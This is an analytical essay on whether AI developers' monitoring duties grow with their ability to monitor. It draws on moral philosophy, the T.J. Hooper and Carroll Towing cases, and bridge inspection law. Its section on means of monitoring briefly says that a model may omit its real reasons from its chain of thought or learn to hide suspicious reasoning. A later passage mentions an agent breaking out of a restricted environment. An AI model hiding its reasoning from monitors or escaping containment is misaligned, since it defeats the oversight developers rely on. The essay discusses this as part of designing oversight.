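# Do AI developers owe more monitoring of deployed systems as they become able to do it?

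## The two principles, and what a developer can watch

An AI developer is a company that trains a model and decides how to release it. A deployed system is a model that the public, business customers or the company's own staff have put to real use. Monitoring is the developer's continuing observation of what that system and its users do. It differs from inspection, which is a deliberate examination at one moment, such as a test before release. Developers monitor to catch fraud and to improve their products, but the hard questions concern serious harm, such as when a user plans violence or suicide, a criminal uses the model to write malicious software, or a model does damage through actions nobody asked for.

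How much monitoring developers owe is unsettled in both ethics and law. A common argument is that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but the means of watching AI systems keep improving, so developers owe more monitoring as they become able to do it. This argument combines two separate ideas. The first, "ought implies can", is the principle that a person has a duty to do something only if able to do it. The second, the widening claim, is that a gain in ability brings a gain in duty. Many people who accept the principle have good reasons to dispute the widening claim.

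It also matters whether the argument is meant to establish a duty to act on a known danger or a duty to look for signs of harm that nobody has noticed yet. Monitoring is a form of looking, but many of the examples that make the argument persuasive are about acting.

### The argument, and what it lacks

In its simplest form the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer has a duty to monitor for a danger only if it can monitor for that danger.
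2. Developers can now monitor for dangers that they could not monitor for before.
3. Therefore developers now have a duty to monitor for those dangers.

O stands for "the developer ought to monitor" and C for "the developer can monitor". Premise 1 is O → C, premise 2 is C, and the conclusion is O. The inference is invalid because it treats O → C as if it were C → O, an error called affirming the consequent. People win the lottery only if they hold a ticket. Anna holds a ticket, but she has probably not won.

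O → C does imply its contrapositive, not-C → not-O: where there is no ability, there is no duty. Philosophers usually credit the principle to Immanuel Kant, who held that if the moral law commands people to become better, they must be capable of becoming better. In practice, people mostly use it as an excuse, since it seems unfair to blame them for what they cannot control. A developer that gains a new monitoring tool loses that excuse, but whether it ought to use the tool depends on whether something other than the ability gives it a duty to do so. Similarly, a man in Lisbon who cannot afford the flight has an excuse for missing a wedding in Oslo. If fares fall enough, he loses the excuse, but whether he ought to go still depends on whether he was invited.

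To reach the conclusion, the argument needs a duty that was there all along:

1. A developer has a standing duty to prevent a certain kind of serious harm from its deployed systems, wherever it can do so at acceptable cost.
2. A new means of monitoring would prevent some of that harm.
3. The cost of using the new means, to the developer and to everyone else, is acceptable.
4. No other means open to the developer would prevent the same harm as well or better for less.
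5. Therefore the developer has a duty to use the new means.

This version is valid, but it barely relies on "ought implies can", which explains only why the developer did no wrong before the new means existed. The conclusion depends mainly on premise 1, which a person can reject without making a logical error. Somebody might hold, for instance, that a developer is responsible for what its model does but not for what a user does with it, much as a maker of kitchen knives does not monitor how its customers use them.

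Premise 1 has the form of a conditional obligation: given B, A is obligatory. A duty of that form does not contain a duty to bring B about. Given that there are hungry people, somebody ought to feed them, and it does not follow that there ought to be hungry people. In the same way, a duty to use a good detector when one has it does not by itself include a duty to build one. Much then hangs on the word "can". A developer can switch on a tool that it already owns, it can buy one that a rival uses, and perhaps it can invent one with two years of research. The widening claim is easy to accept for the tool in the drawer and gets steadily harder to accept along that line. (An inability that the developer chose for itself, say by keeping no records, makes a weaker excuse.)

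The argument includes premise 4 because a better method can replace an old duty instead of adding a new one. Suppose a developer pays staff to read one conversation in every ten thousand, picked at random, because nothing better exists. Then it acquires a program that scores every conversation for signs of danger. The random reading was only the best available way of meeting a duty, so once the program works better, the staff can stop, or read only enough to check the program. They may even owe it to the strangers whose conversations they were reading to stop. The developer's ability has grown, yet its staff read less than before. Greater ability increases the amount of harm that a developer has no excuse for missing, but it doesn't always create a duty to monitor more, even if we fully accept premise 1.

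### Singer, Jonas and Ozbekhan

The best-known defence of something like premise 1 is the philosopher Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written while at least nine million refugees from East Bengal were destitute. Singer argued that if people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. He also offered a weaker version, which requires people to prevent only very bad things, and only when they would sacrifice nothing "morally significant". He gave the example of a person who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. The person ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little compared with the child's life.

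Both versions make the duty conditional on ability, so the duty expands as ability does, though the principle stays the same. Singer himself concluded that the duty now reaches people ten thousand miles away. Favoring the poor of one's own town over famine victims in India may once have made sense, he argued, because a helper could judge and meet nearby needs more reliably. Instant communication and fast transport changed that, since expert observers stationed in famine-prone areas can direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as well as a donor could help someone on the same block.

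Singer's argument applies differently in three ways when the helper is an AI developer. The first is that the walker at the pond spoils his own clothes, while a developer that reads conversations mainly sacrifices its users' privacy. The weaker version of the argument may then impose no duty to monitor, because it requires no morally significant sacrifice, and the loss of privacy is surely one. Under the stronger version, the developer has to weigh the loss of privacy against the harm it could prevent, and a small intrusion may well be justified to save a life. But Singer counted "doing something that is wrong in itself" among the sacrifices, and some people would say that secretly reading private messages is wrong in itself.

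Singer's two cases involve a duty to act on harm that is already known. The child in the pond is in plain sight, and Singer stressed that the Bengal emergency had so much publicity that nobody could claim ignorance. A duty to look would require the walker to go out of his way to check the pond. That is reasonable to ask if children often fall in and checking takes little effort, and more reasonable still if the walker dug the pond. Singer's principle applies equally whoever dug it, so it leaves out what is probably the strongest reason for asking AI developers to check, which is that they built the systems that may do the harm.

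Singer also denied that the presence of other potential helpers lessens anyone's duty. On this view, a developer could not excuse itself by pointing to rivals who do not monitor their systems either. But Singer allowed that when a person can expect others to contribute, the circumstances differ and each owes less. Many models reach the public through a deployer, a business or organisation that uses the model in its own product. The developer may owe less monitoring for a danger if the deployer actually monitors for it, but the developer's duty is unchanged if the deployer merely ought to.

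The principle sets no fixed limit on what it demands. Singer accepted that, given the state of the world, people ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering, and he took this as a criticism of ordinary standards, not an objection to his argument. A developer that followed him would keep adding monitoring until the next addition required a moral sacrifice about as great as the harm it prevented. Readers who find such a demand on donors absurd will object to it for companies too. But in one reply to the charge that he demands too much, Singer suggested that what people can do depends greatly on what those around them do and expect of them. This applies well to an industry, where a level of monitoring that looks impossible to a company when no competitor attempts it may look ordinary five years later.

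Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher of technology, concluded by a different argument that responsibility widens with power. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that older ethics dealt with the near and the present. Nobody blamed a person for the remote effects of a well-meant act, because human power did not reach far and so required little foresight. Modern technology extended that reach. Once humans had the power to damage nature as a whole, they became responsible for it, and knowledge became a duty in its own right: "the knowledge must be commensurate with the causal scale of our action".

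Jonas's argument fits monitoring better than the pond does, because it describes a duty to find out, and that duty falls on those whose own power creates the danger. But Jonas had in mind the power to affect the world, not the power to observe it, and people arguing about AI developers tend to confuse the two. The ability to watch can grow while the danger stays the same, as when a developer gets a better filter for an existing chatbot. The duty is then unchanged, and the new filter may simply replace the old one. The danger can also grow while the ability to watch stays the same, as when a developer lets a model run programs and send messages but has no better way of following what it does. Jonas's argument is strongest in this second situation, where the popular argument from improved ability has no force.

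Jonas expected foresight to lag behind technical power. He treated this lag as ethically important in itself, and held that those who act must recognise their ignorance as part of policing their own power. Under "ought implies can", a developer that cannot monitor a dangerous system has no duty to monitor it. But it can nearly always withhold the system or limit who uses it, and being unable to monitor the system does not excuse failing to do either.

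Jonas put the link between power and duty more starkly in his later book *The Imperative of Responsibility*. The sociologist Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, quotes him as holding that a human being who can have responsibility must have it, since "the mere capacity is the sufficient condition for the actuality". Jonas means the capacity to bear responsibility at all, which he thinks only humans have. So although the sentence reads like "can implies ought", it makes humans answerable for the rest of nature without creating a separate duty for each new tool. Chernilo also finds something naive, even troubling, in the way Jonas bases duties directly on nature. Jonas's example from nature is a parent's care for a child, but most users of AI systems are adults who have not asked for that kind of care.

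In *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*, Moser (2016) contrasts Jonas's theory with older ones, in which the holder of power (God, the sovereign, the law) demanded that the subject justify himself. On Moser's account, Jonas's theory requires the powerful to justify themselves to the fragile. This gives reasons both for and against monitoring, because a teenager in distress is vulnerable both to what a chatbot may write and to a company that reads and stores her messages.

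The warning against any step from "can" to "ought" is older than either essay. Hasan Ozbekhan was director of planning at the System Development Corporation, a military research and software company. The subtitle of his paper *The Triumph of Technology* (1967), "'can' implies 'ought'", reverses Kant's formula to describe a civilisation that regards its technology as triumphant. Ozbekhan proposed that planners establish norms first and then assess what is feasible in the light of them, so that policy would escape what he called the prison of "expediency".

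His order of work is a useful test for the repaired argument. A developer that reasons "we have a program that can flag sad conversations, so we must run it" has chosen its goal by what is feasible. If it starts from premise 1 instead, it has to name the harm first and may then find that the tool it has is a poor fit. The test applies equally to those who build the systems, since being able to release a model is no reason to release it.

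### Detecting, interpreting and intervening

"Able to monitor" covers three separate abilities, and premise 2 of the repaired argument requires all of them. Detecting means receiving a signal that something may be wrong. Interpreting means working out what the signal means, such as whether a detailed description of a shooting comes from a novelist, a frightened witness or someone planning one. Intervening means doing something that lowers the chance of harm, such as refusing a request, stopping a running task, closing an account or calling the police.

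A weakness in any one of these three abilities limits how much harm a developer can prevent. Let d be the share of truly dangerous cases that a developer detects, i the share of those that it interprets correctly, and v the share of correctly interpreted cases in which its intervention averts the harm. The share of harm prevented is d × i × v. With invented values of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5, the developer prevents 13.5 per cent. Raising detection to 0.99, a large technical improvement, increases that only to about 15 per cent, while doubling interpretation to 0.6, with detection still at 0.9, doubles it to 27 per cent. So a claim that developers "can now see" some danger bears on what they owe only if it comes with an account of how well they can interpret what they see and intervene. Detection has limited value of its own, since a developer may learn from it how common a problem is, but that doesn't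 prevent the harm in the case at hand.

### The means of monitoring

The cheapest tool is the classifier, a program that scores messages or actions for signs of a given danger. A developer trains it on labelled examples, sets a threshold, and has every message above the threshold blocked or passed on for review. Classifiers are fast enough to check everything, but real threats are so rare that most alarms can be false. Suppose there are ten million conversations in a day and one in 100,000 involves a real threat, which makes 100 threats. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand produces 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Reviewers must then read about 112 conversations to find one threat. If the false-alarm rate falls tenfold, they need to read only about twelve. This gain in ability reduces the company's work, and it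 also means that fewer users have their harmless conversations read.

When a classifier raises an alarm, trained human reviewers read the flagged conversation and decide what it means. They handle context better than a simple classifier, but they are slow and expensive, they also make mistakes, and users may mind a person reading their conversations far more than a program doing so. Developers can also use a second AI model to sort the alarms before reviewers see them, which saves labour but adds another source of error.

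Aggregate monitoring studies patterns across many conversations without singling out any one person. A program might summarise each conversation with the names removed, then group similar summaries and count them, so that analysts see, for example, several hundred requests for the same kind of fraud. This can reveal a danger that nobody thought to train a classifier for, but analysts cannot use it to rescue a particular person, because the method deliberately discards the information needed to identify them.

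Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps by running programs, opening web pages or sending messages. A developer can record each command an agent runs, along with its time, its result and the account the agent used. These records are a more reliable account of what happened than the agent's own summary, but they are long, and one harmful operation may consist of a thousand steps that each look harmless.

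Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another model can read it for signs of a bad plan before the plan becomes an action. A system's monitorability is how well observers can read its behaviour and reasoning. The chain of thought is useful but incomplete evidence, because a model may reach a decision for reasons it never writes down. Also, if a developer trains a model to avoid suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave the suspicious part out and do the same thing anyway.

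The last method examines a model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it works. Researchers can train a small detector, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers that accompany deception or a dangerous subject. In principle, a probe could detect things that the model does not write. Interpreting the results is the weak part, since a pattern that accompanied deception in the laboratory may mean something else in real use.

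The methods a developer can use depend on where the model runs. In a consumer app, the developer runs the model, owns the interface and usually holds the user's account and history. In a business service, the developer or its cloud partner still controls the servers that run the model, but the customer builds the product around it, and often only the customer knows who the end user is. In internal use, the developer's own staff use the model. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone can run the model on their own machines.

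| Means | Consumer app | Business service | Internal use | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Yes | Yes, as text passes through | Yes | No; users can remove any that come with the model |
| Human review | Yes | Only if the contract lets the developer keep and read text | Yes | No |
| Aggregate monitoring | Yes | Partly; patterns by customer, seldom by end user | Yes | Only from public reports |
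| Records of agents' actions | Yes, for actions through the developer's servers | Partly; the customer may hold the rest | Yes | No |
| Chain of thought | Yes | Yes, as text passes through | Yes | No |
| Model internals | Yes | Yes, where the developer controls the servers | Yes | Only in the developer's own copy |

What a developer can watch in the business column depends heavily on contracts. Under zero data retention, the developer does not keep customers' prompts and outputs. A classifier can still score a message as it comes in, but nobody can go back to the conversation a week later, so the developer mostly can't work out what an alarm meant. With internal use, the people being observed are the developer's own employees. The developer can see nearly everything and can hardly ever say truthfully that it was unable to look, but it doesn't have enough attention to give to everything it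 can see. For open weights, the developer has to rely almost entirely on inspection before release instead of monitoring.

### Five questions for any case

Before AI, radio on ships, sensors on bridges and screening tests in medicine all raised the question of whether people who become able to monitor more have a duty to do so, and the answers differed. Five questions show why the repaired argument succeeds in one setting and fails in another.

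1. Who created the risk? A passer-by and the person who dug the pond do not owe the same care. Where a developer's model does the harm itself, premise 1 is hard to deny. Where a user brings the harm and the model is one tool among several, the premise needs a separate defence. Some relationships of trust also carry a duty to find out whoever caused the danger.

2. Who can see it? The developer, the deployer, the user's family and the state each see different parts. "Can" has to mean a definite party with a definite instrument, and it has to cover interpretation as well as detection.

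3. What does looking cost, errors included? Money and staff time are the easy part, and negligence law has a formula for weighing such a burden against the harm it might avert. False alarms belong in the sum, with whatever follows from them: a locked account, a frightened user, a police visit to a novelist. So do missed cases, when people relax because they believe that somebody is watching.

4. What do the people watched lose? Privacy is the obvious loss. There is also the person who stops asking an embarrassing medical question because a stranger might read it, and who bears that cost even if no stranger ever does. Consent matters, and so does the choice between a method that reads one person's words and a method that only counts patterns.

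5. What can anyone do with the result? A developer can stop its own agent in seconds. It can close a violent user's account, though he may open another elsewhere the same afternoon, and for a copy of an open-weight model on somebody else's computer it can do next to nothing. Where no useful action follows from a finding, the watched bear the cost of looking and no one is safer for it.

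## Tugboat radios: how a cheap instrument changed the standard of care

The best-known American court decision on whether people have a duty to use a new instrument concerns two tugboats without working radios. It was decided under negligence law, which requires a person who injures somebody by taking too little care to pay for the loss. The standard of care is the level of precaution that courts expect of a reasonable person in the same position, and it can rise when better precautions become available.

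### The storm of March 1928

On 7 March 1928 the tugs T. J. Hooper and Montrose left Hampton Roads, Virginia, for New York and New England, each towing three barges full of coal. Around midnight on the 8th, in good weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only port of refuge on the way to New York. The next day the wind rose to a gale off New Jersey, and by then turning back would have been more dangerous than going on. The last barge in each tow leaked, its pumps failed, and it sank on 10 March. Both crews survived.

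The coal owners and the barge owners blamed the tugs. In *The T.J. Hooper*, 53 F.2d 107 (S.D.N.Y. 1931), the trial judge, Coxe, found no fault with how the two masters had judged the weather. Their barometers had shown only normal movements, and the one worrying sign that evening was a ring around the moon. But four other tugs with similar tows had left the Virginia Capes the same afternoon, and all four took shelter at the breakwater on 8 March. Three of their masters testified, and each had received a radio forecast of strengthening easterly winds. Coxe concluded that none of the three would have stopped without it.

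The Hooper and the Montrose had radios too, but these belonged to the masters and did not work properly. The Hooper's was practically useless before the voyage began, and the Montrose's was "a home made set". The master of the Montrose admitted that he would certainly have gone in for shelter if he had received the forecasts. The case against the tugs therefore depended on whether their owner had a duty to supply working radios. No statute required this for tugs of that type, but Coxe held that the owner had the duty anyway, because the standard for a seaworthy vessel rises as knowledge and equipment improve, whether or not Congress has acted.

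The owner appealed, and three judges upheld the decision in an opinion by Learned Hand. The last forecast before the tugs passed the breakwater had predicted winds becoming "fresh to strong". Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)*, conceded that this hardly predicted a gale that reached 56 miles an hour, but he thought a prudent master who heard it would have taken shelter. A weak warning was enough because acting on it would have done little more than delay the tows. The warning also had to come in time, and the Weather Bureau didn't order a storm warning at the breakwater until 9.30 on the morning of 9 March, too late to help either tow.

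Neither barge was fit for the voyage. One leaked more than a foot a day, and the other was overloaded. Sound barges would probably have survived the gale, but the tugs were still liable, because Hand held that a master may not expose his tow to every danger that a sound tow would survive. The courts split the loss between the tugs' owner and the barges' owner. If a court reasoned the same way about AI, a developer could not escape all blame by showing that the deployer had built a careless product around its model.

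### Two judges on custom

Coxe and Hand agreed on the result but disagreed about what other tug owners did. One master had testified that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs carried radios. Coxe took this as almost a universal practice and inferred the owner's duty largely from it. Hand replied that many of the sets were the masters' own, "partly a toy", and that only one company supplied them, so owners had no general custom of doing so. (The evidence was muddled. Coxe reported one master's testimony that his company had equipped his tug, then listed the same tug among those whose masters owned the radio.)

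Hand held that the tug owner could not defend itself by pointing out that the trade had not generally adopted radios. He wrote that what is prudent is usually what most people in a trade do, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and courts must in the end decide what care requires. He did not strictly need to go so far, because some tugs had radios and others did not. In such a case, he added, those who thought the device necessary were right and the others were too slack.

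Later courts adopted his broader statement, and a federal court in Wisconsin cited it as recently as 2023 in a suit against the machinery maker Caterpillar. A company can still offer evidence that it followed the custom of its industry, but that evidence is not a complete defence.

On this reasoning, AI developers could not excuse a failure to monitor for some danger by showing that none of them did it. Once one developer started, people suing the others would point to it. But Hand's narrower remark, that those who adopt a device are right, does not always hold for early adopters of monitoring. A company may scan conversations mainly to improve its product, or may give too little weight to what its users lose. The tugs that carried radios were good evidence of what prudence required because a radio had almost no drawbacks.

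Hand's opinion also fits each premise of the repaired argument. The tugs already owed reasonable care to the barges they towed. With a working radio, the masters would have received the warning, and they had no other way to learn of the danger. A set cost little and was reasonably reliable if maintained. A hotel keeper on the New Jersey shore with an excellent receiver would have owed the barges nothing, because he had no duty of care towards them.

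### The Hand formula

Fifteen years later, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, 159 F.2d 169 (2d Cir. 1947), Hand turned the weighing of cost against danger into a formula. The barge Anna C broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944 after a tug's crew readjusted its lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the bottom of the barge. Two tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the bargee, the man in charge of it, had gone ashore the evening before. Hand treated the bargee's absence as a cause of the sinking but not of the collision, so the barge's owner bore a third of the sinking loss and none of the collision damage.

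To decide whether the owner should have kept a man on board, Hand used three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the injury L that would follow if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

The owner therefore had a greater duty to watch the barge in a crowded harbour, or with a storm coming, than at a quiet pier. Hand also considered the watchman, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He required a man on board only during the working hours of daylight, unless the man had a good excuse for being away.

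Courts rarely have figures for all three variables, but an invented example shows how the formula applies to monitoring. Suppose that one conversation in 10 million leads to a loss of 5 million dollars. The expected loss is then 50 cents a conversation. Monitoring seldom prevents every loss, so P × L has to be multiplied by the share that it does prevent. If that share is 30 per cent, monitoring is worth 15 cents a conversation:

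0.3 × (1 / 10,000,000) × $5,000,000 = $0.15

Having staff read every conversation, at 2 dollars each, costs about thirteen times what it is worth, so a developer that doesn't do it is not negligent. A classifier that costs a tenth of a cent per conversation is easily justified, since its benefit is 150 times its cost. The widening claim is most convincing here because only the price of the precaution has changed.

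Now suppose the classifier also raises a false alarm in one conversation in 1,000, and each false alarm costs 200 dollars in staff time, locked accounts and distress. That adds 20 cents per conversation, raising the burden to 20.1 cents. The benefit is still 15 cents, so the classifier fails the test. Over 10 million conversations, the developer would prevent 1.5 million dollars of harm on average, but the 10,000 false alarms would cost 2 million dollars.

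The answer reverses again if the classifier improves. With one false alarm in 10,000 conversations, the burden is only 2.1 cents. The developer could also keep the poorer classifier and pay a reviewer 2 dollars to read each flagged conversation before anybody acts on it. If the reviewer dismisses nine false alarms in ten, the burden falls to 2.3 cents: 0.1 for the classifier, 0.2 for the reading and 2 for the remaining false alarms. Even if the reviewer wrongly dismisses a third of the real threats, the benefit is still 10 cents. Paying people to read every conversation is far too expensive, but paying them to read the flagged ones is well worth it, provided that a user loses little when a stranger reads a harmless conversation.

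Much of the harm from a false alarm falls on users, so a developer that counted only its own expenses would run even the classifier that fails the test. A court might not include users' losses in B, though Hand's concern for the bargee suggests that burdens on other people belong there. A developer also can hardly estimate P for a danger it has never looked for. That is a reason to start with something inexpensive, perhaps aggregate monitoring, before deciding whether anything more intrusive is worth the burden.

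### Negligence law and AI developers

American courts are only beginning to decide the first large group of suits over general-purpose AI models. According to Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only kind of injury liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Product liability, which can make a seller pay for a defect without proof of carelessness, may also apply, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

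Many legal scholars would prefer strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms however careful it was. A court would then not need to decide how much monitoring the developer owed. The developer would decide for itself by comparing the cost of monitoring with the damages it expected to avoid. Ramakrishnan defends negligence instead, partly because it lets courts consider a model's benefits to the wider public, which stricter rules might suppress. Negligence can also cover harm from models that a developer uses only internally, where product liability would often not apply.

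However, Ramakrishnan finds a serious gap in American negligence law, which imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. A developer might carelessly release a sales agent that defrauds a customer, or a chatbot that foreseeably draws a child into sexual conversations and causes severe distress. Under existing doctrine, the victim may have no negligence claim, even if the developer had an excellent classifier for that danger and left it switched off. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to cases where the model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

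Ramakrishnan also proposes making carelessness easier to prove. The cargo owners in the tug case could identify the missing precaution and call witnesses who had used it, but a family suing an AI developer may not know what monitoring was available to the company. Under his "behavioral malfunction doctrine", a clear malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide, would be enough by itself for a jury to consider whether the developer was careless.

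Ramakrishnan's most important point for monitoring is that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. A developer that searches its records and discovers a pattern of harm has produced evidence for the next person who sues, and it can no longer call the next injury unforeseeable. The tug case partly answers this problem, because the owner was liable even though its masters had not heard the broadcasts that a cheap radio would have picked up. But the court knew what Arlington had broadcast, whereas outsiders may never learn what a search of a developer's records would have revealed. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits after the event are not enough, and that public bodies or independent experts need the power to make sure developers investigate properly.

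An earlier article, *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020), was more pessimistic about negligence law. It dealt with doctors, drivers and financial advisers who rely on AI tools, not with developers. Selbst observed that no theory of negligence makes people liable for harm that greater care could not have prevented, which is the legal version of "ought implies can". If an AI tool finds patterns that humans can't recognize, its user may be unable to tell when it is wrong, and an injured patient or client then has nobody to sue for carelessness. Developers face less of this difficulty because they can compare thousands of failures, while a doctor sees one puzzling recommendation.

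Selbst also doubted that standards of care would rise with experience, as they had for earlier technologies, because AI changes quickly, depends heavily on context and comes from secretive companies. The secrecy would make developers' practices harder to compare than those of tugboat operators. Coxe could question three masters who had heard the forecasts and gone into harbour. A court judging a developer's monitoring would need to know which classifiers rival companies run and how they set the thresholds, but companies have reasons to hide this, including the fear of helping people evade detection.

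### What the radio leaves out

Any vessel within two or three hundred miles could hear Arlington's weather forecasts. A master who listened learned nothing about the men on his barges, so nobody lost any privacy, and a false alarm meant an unnecessary stop in harbour.

A developer that monitors conversations learns about danger from what its users write. The tug owner would have done something similar by hiding microphones in the barges' cabins. He might have heard something useful, since the master of one lost barge knew it had always leaked, and the master of the other had protested that it carried too much coal. But even if the microphones had cost no more than a radio, that would not have justified listening to the crews.

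The tug owner also had a relationship with the people he might harm. He did not cause the storm, but he had agreed to tow other people's barges along that coast, and those people depended on his captains' decisions. A developer has a comparable relationship with a user whom its model may injure. Its relationship with a stranger whom a user may attack is much weaker, so a duty to warn that stranger needs a separate argument.

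The radio is a better guide to a developer's duty to watch its own agents, because the developer has set them to work and can record their commands at low cost. The records may contain users' private data, but the developer can search them for dangerous commands without reading everything users have written.

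## Bridges and pipelines: inspection duties and the instruments behind them

Unlike the tugs, which needed a warning about the weather, a bridge can fail because of a crack that has grown inside it for decades. Its owner has to look for such cracks, and whether inspection helps depends partly on how the bridge was designed many years earlier.

### The Silver Bridge

At about 5 p.m. on 15 December 1967, the Silver Bridge, which carried a highway over the Ohio River at Point Pleasant, West Virginia, collapsed within about a minute. Thirty-one of the 37 vehicles on it fell, and 46 people died.

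The roadway hung from two chains made of eyebars, long steel bars with a hole at each end. Each link was a pair of bars side by side, joined to the next link by a pin through the holes. According to *Collapse of U.S. 35 Highway Bridge*, a summary by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the steel around the lower half of a hole in one bar snapped. The steel around the upper half then tore, the neighbouring bar slipped off the pin, and the chain parted. STRUCTURE magazine's *Silver Bridge Failure 1967 (aka Point Pleasant Bridge)* quotes the agency's 1968 interim report, which described total collapse as "a certainty" from that moment because of how the towers rested on their supports.

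The flaw had grown over the bridge's 40 years through stress corrosion and corrosion fatigue, in which rust and load together crack steel that might have withstood either alone. The engineers who designed the bridge in 1927 did not know that this could happen to such steel in ordinary country air. Inspectors could not see the spot, and the NTSB concluded that no method known even in 1970 could have found the flaw without taking the joint apart. The West Virginia Department of Transportation's *Silver Bridge* calls taking it apart "a practical impossibility".

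"Ought implies can" therefore excuses the inspectors for missing the crack, but it excuses the designers less. Although they could not have predicted this kind of corrosion, they could have asked what would happen if a bar broke, whatever the cause. They built a bridge that could not survive the loss of one bar, with joints that nobody could examine properly.

### Inspection standards and longer intervals

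In 1968 Congress ordered the Secretary of Transportation to set national standards for bridge inspection. NTSB (1970) urged the government to make the new safety requirements binding for all highway bridges, because most of the older ones were outside the federally aided road system. Congress did not extend the standards to bridges on all public roads until 1978. In 1987 it added special procedures for underwater parts and for "fracture-critical" members, which are steel parts under tension whose failure would probably bring down some or all of the bridge. Congress had to pass new laws to widen the duty in these ways, and inspectors could have examined many of the additional bridges with the tools they already had.

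The usual interval between routine bridge inspections is 24 months. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA)'s *National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2022) made the interval depend more on risk. Inspectors rate the main parts of a bridge from 0 to 9. A rating of 3 or less for a major part requires an inspection at least every 12 months, though inspectors may examine only the affected area if the problem is local. A bridge with ratings of at least 6 that also meets tests for strength, erosion around its foundations and other features can wait 48 months. States could already use that interval for some bridges, but they no longer need federal approval. The interval can reach 72 months, with a simpler check halfway through, under a more elaborate risk analysis that the FHWA must approve.

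The FHWA estimated that the longer intervals would save $131 million to $322 million over ten years, but it presented them mainly as a way to direct limited staff and money to the bridges that need them. Some commenters wanted to keep a 24-month limit for bridges with fracture-critical members. The FHWA replied that the failure of such a member would have grave consequences, but the risk could still be low if failure was very unlikely. This reasoning follows the Hand formula, under which a precaution that used to be worth its cost may no longer be once an owner has good evidence that P is small.

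Better instruments can also reduce the number of inspections. Let p be the chance that one inspection finds a crack, and n the number of inspections between the time the crack becomes detectable and the time it becomes dangerous. If the inspections are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a crack is detectable for eight years, and an inspector has an even chance of finding it each time. Inspections every two years give four chances, and all four miss it about 6 per cent of the time. With only two inspections, four years apart, both miss it 25 per cent of the time. But if a better instrument raises the chance of detection to 80 per cent, two inspections both miss it only 4 per cent of the time, so the owner can inspect half as often and catch more cracks than with four inspections using the old instrument.

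An owner can also reduce its inspection duty by showing that a bridge is safer than ordinary practice assumes. Inspectors normally examine fracture-critical members from within arm's reach. A research appendix, *NSTM Hands-On Inspection Interval Assessment*, reports that this costs two to five times as much as a routine inspection, and that bridges with such members have considerable reserve strength that ordinary practice ignores. Under the 2022 rule, an owner no longer owes the hands-on inspection if it proves by a recognised method that the rest of the bridge, or the rest of the member, could carry the load after a break. It must still carry out the other inspections.

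The FHWA was more cautious about new technology. It allows drones and similar tools to "supplement but not supplant" human inspectors, partly because a drone cannot tap steel or concrete with a hammer and listen for a flaw. It also dropped a proposed requirement to assess parts of a bridge that inspectors cannot see, after commenters objected that the available methods were sometimes unnecessary, expensive or unproven. It said it had never meant routine inspections to cover parts such as buried foundations. So more than fifty years after a hidden crack destroyed the Silver Bridge, federal law still requires special tests for hidden cracks only where there is a particular reason for concern.

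### The crack in the Memphis bridge

The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi between Memphis and Arkansas. On 11 May 2021, inspectors from the contractor Michael Baker International were examining its cables when they saw that one of the steel girders holding the arch together had broken more than halfway through. Authorities closed the bridge that day. It reopened on 2 August after $10 million in repairs, according to the Arkansas transportation department (ARDOT 2022).

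Earlier images showed the damage. Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues (2021), in *I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation*, identified a crack in drone video that the same contractor had taken in May 2019, and what looked like one in a photograph that a kayaker took in 2016. According to Roads & Bridges' *Arkansas DOT confirms failure in I-40 bridge inspection process*, in 2019, too, the contractor was inspecting the cables and the upper part of the bridge, not the steel below. Three days after the bridge closed, when people knew where to look, ARDOT (2021) confirmed that the video showed the damage.

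It seems fair to expect people who review a recording for one purpose to report an obvious sign of some other danger, but unreasonable to expect everyone who stores a recording to search it for every possible danger. After somebody discovers a new kind of failure, it also seems fair to expect owners to search their old recordings for earlier signs of it. An AI developer that learns how one of its agents broke out of a restricted environment has a similar reason to search the records of its other agents.

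Arkansas already had a duty to inspect the girder at arm's length every year, and those inspections, rather than the video, were its main chance to find the crack. UALR Public Radio's *How Authorities Missed the Flaw That Nearly Brought Down the I-40 Bridge* (2022) describes how ARDOT first blamed a single inspector, whom it fired, and later acknowledged that a colleague had examined the girder in 2018. If the crack was visible from 2016 and each yearly inspection had an even chance of finding it, five in a row would miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. That calculation assumes the inspections were independent, but they probably weren't, because they mostly involved the same man and relied on the same written procedure, about 200 words long. Running the same weak classifier over the same conversation five times would have the same problem, since it would make the same mistake each time.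 ARDOT has since put a professional engineer on site for inspections of major bridges.

A more powerful instrument had also failed. In 1982 Tennessee had the bridge's welds tested with ultrasound, which detects flaws below the surface by their echoes. In the weld that later broke, the test recorded a harmless-looking defect one inch long but missed two much larger cracks, which the laboratory measured in 2021 at roughly seven and eight inches. A Tennessee official thought the testers had examined too narrow a strip because they did not know a factory repair had made this weld wider than the others.

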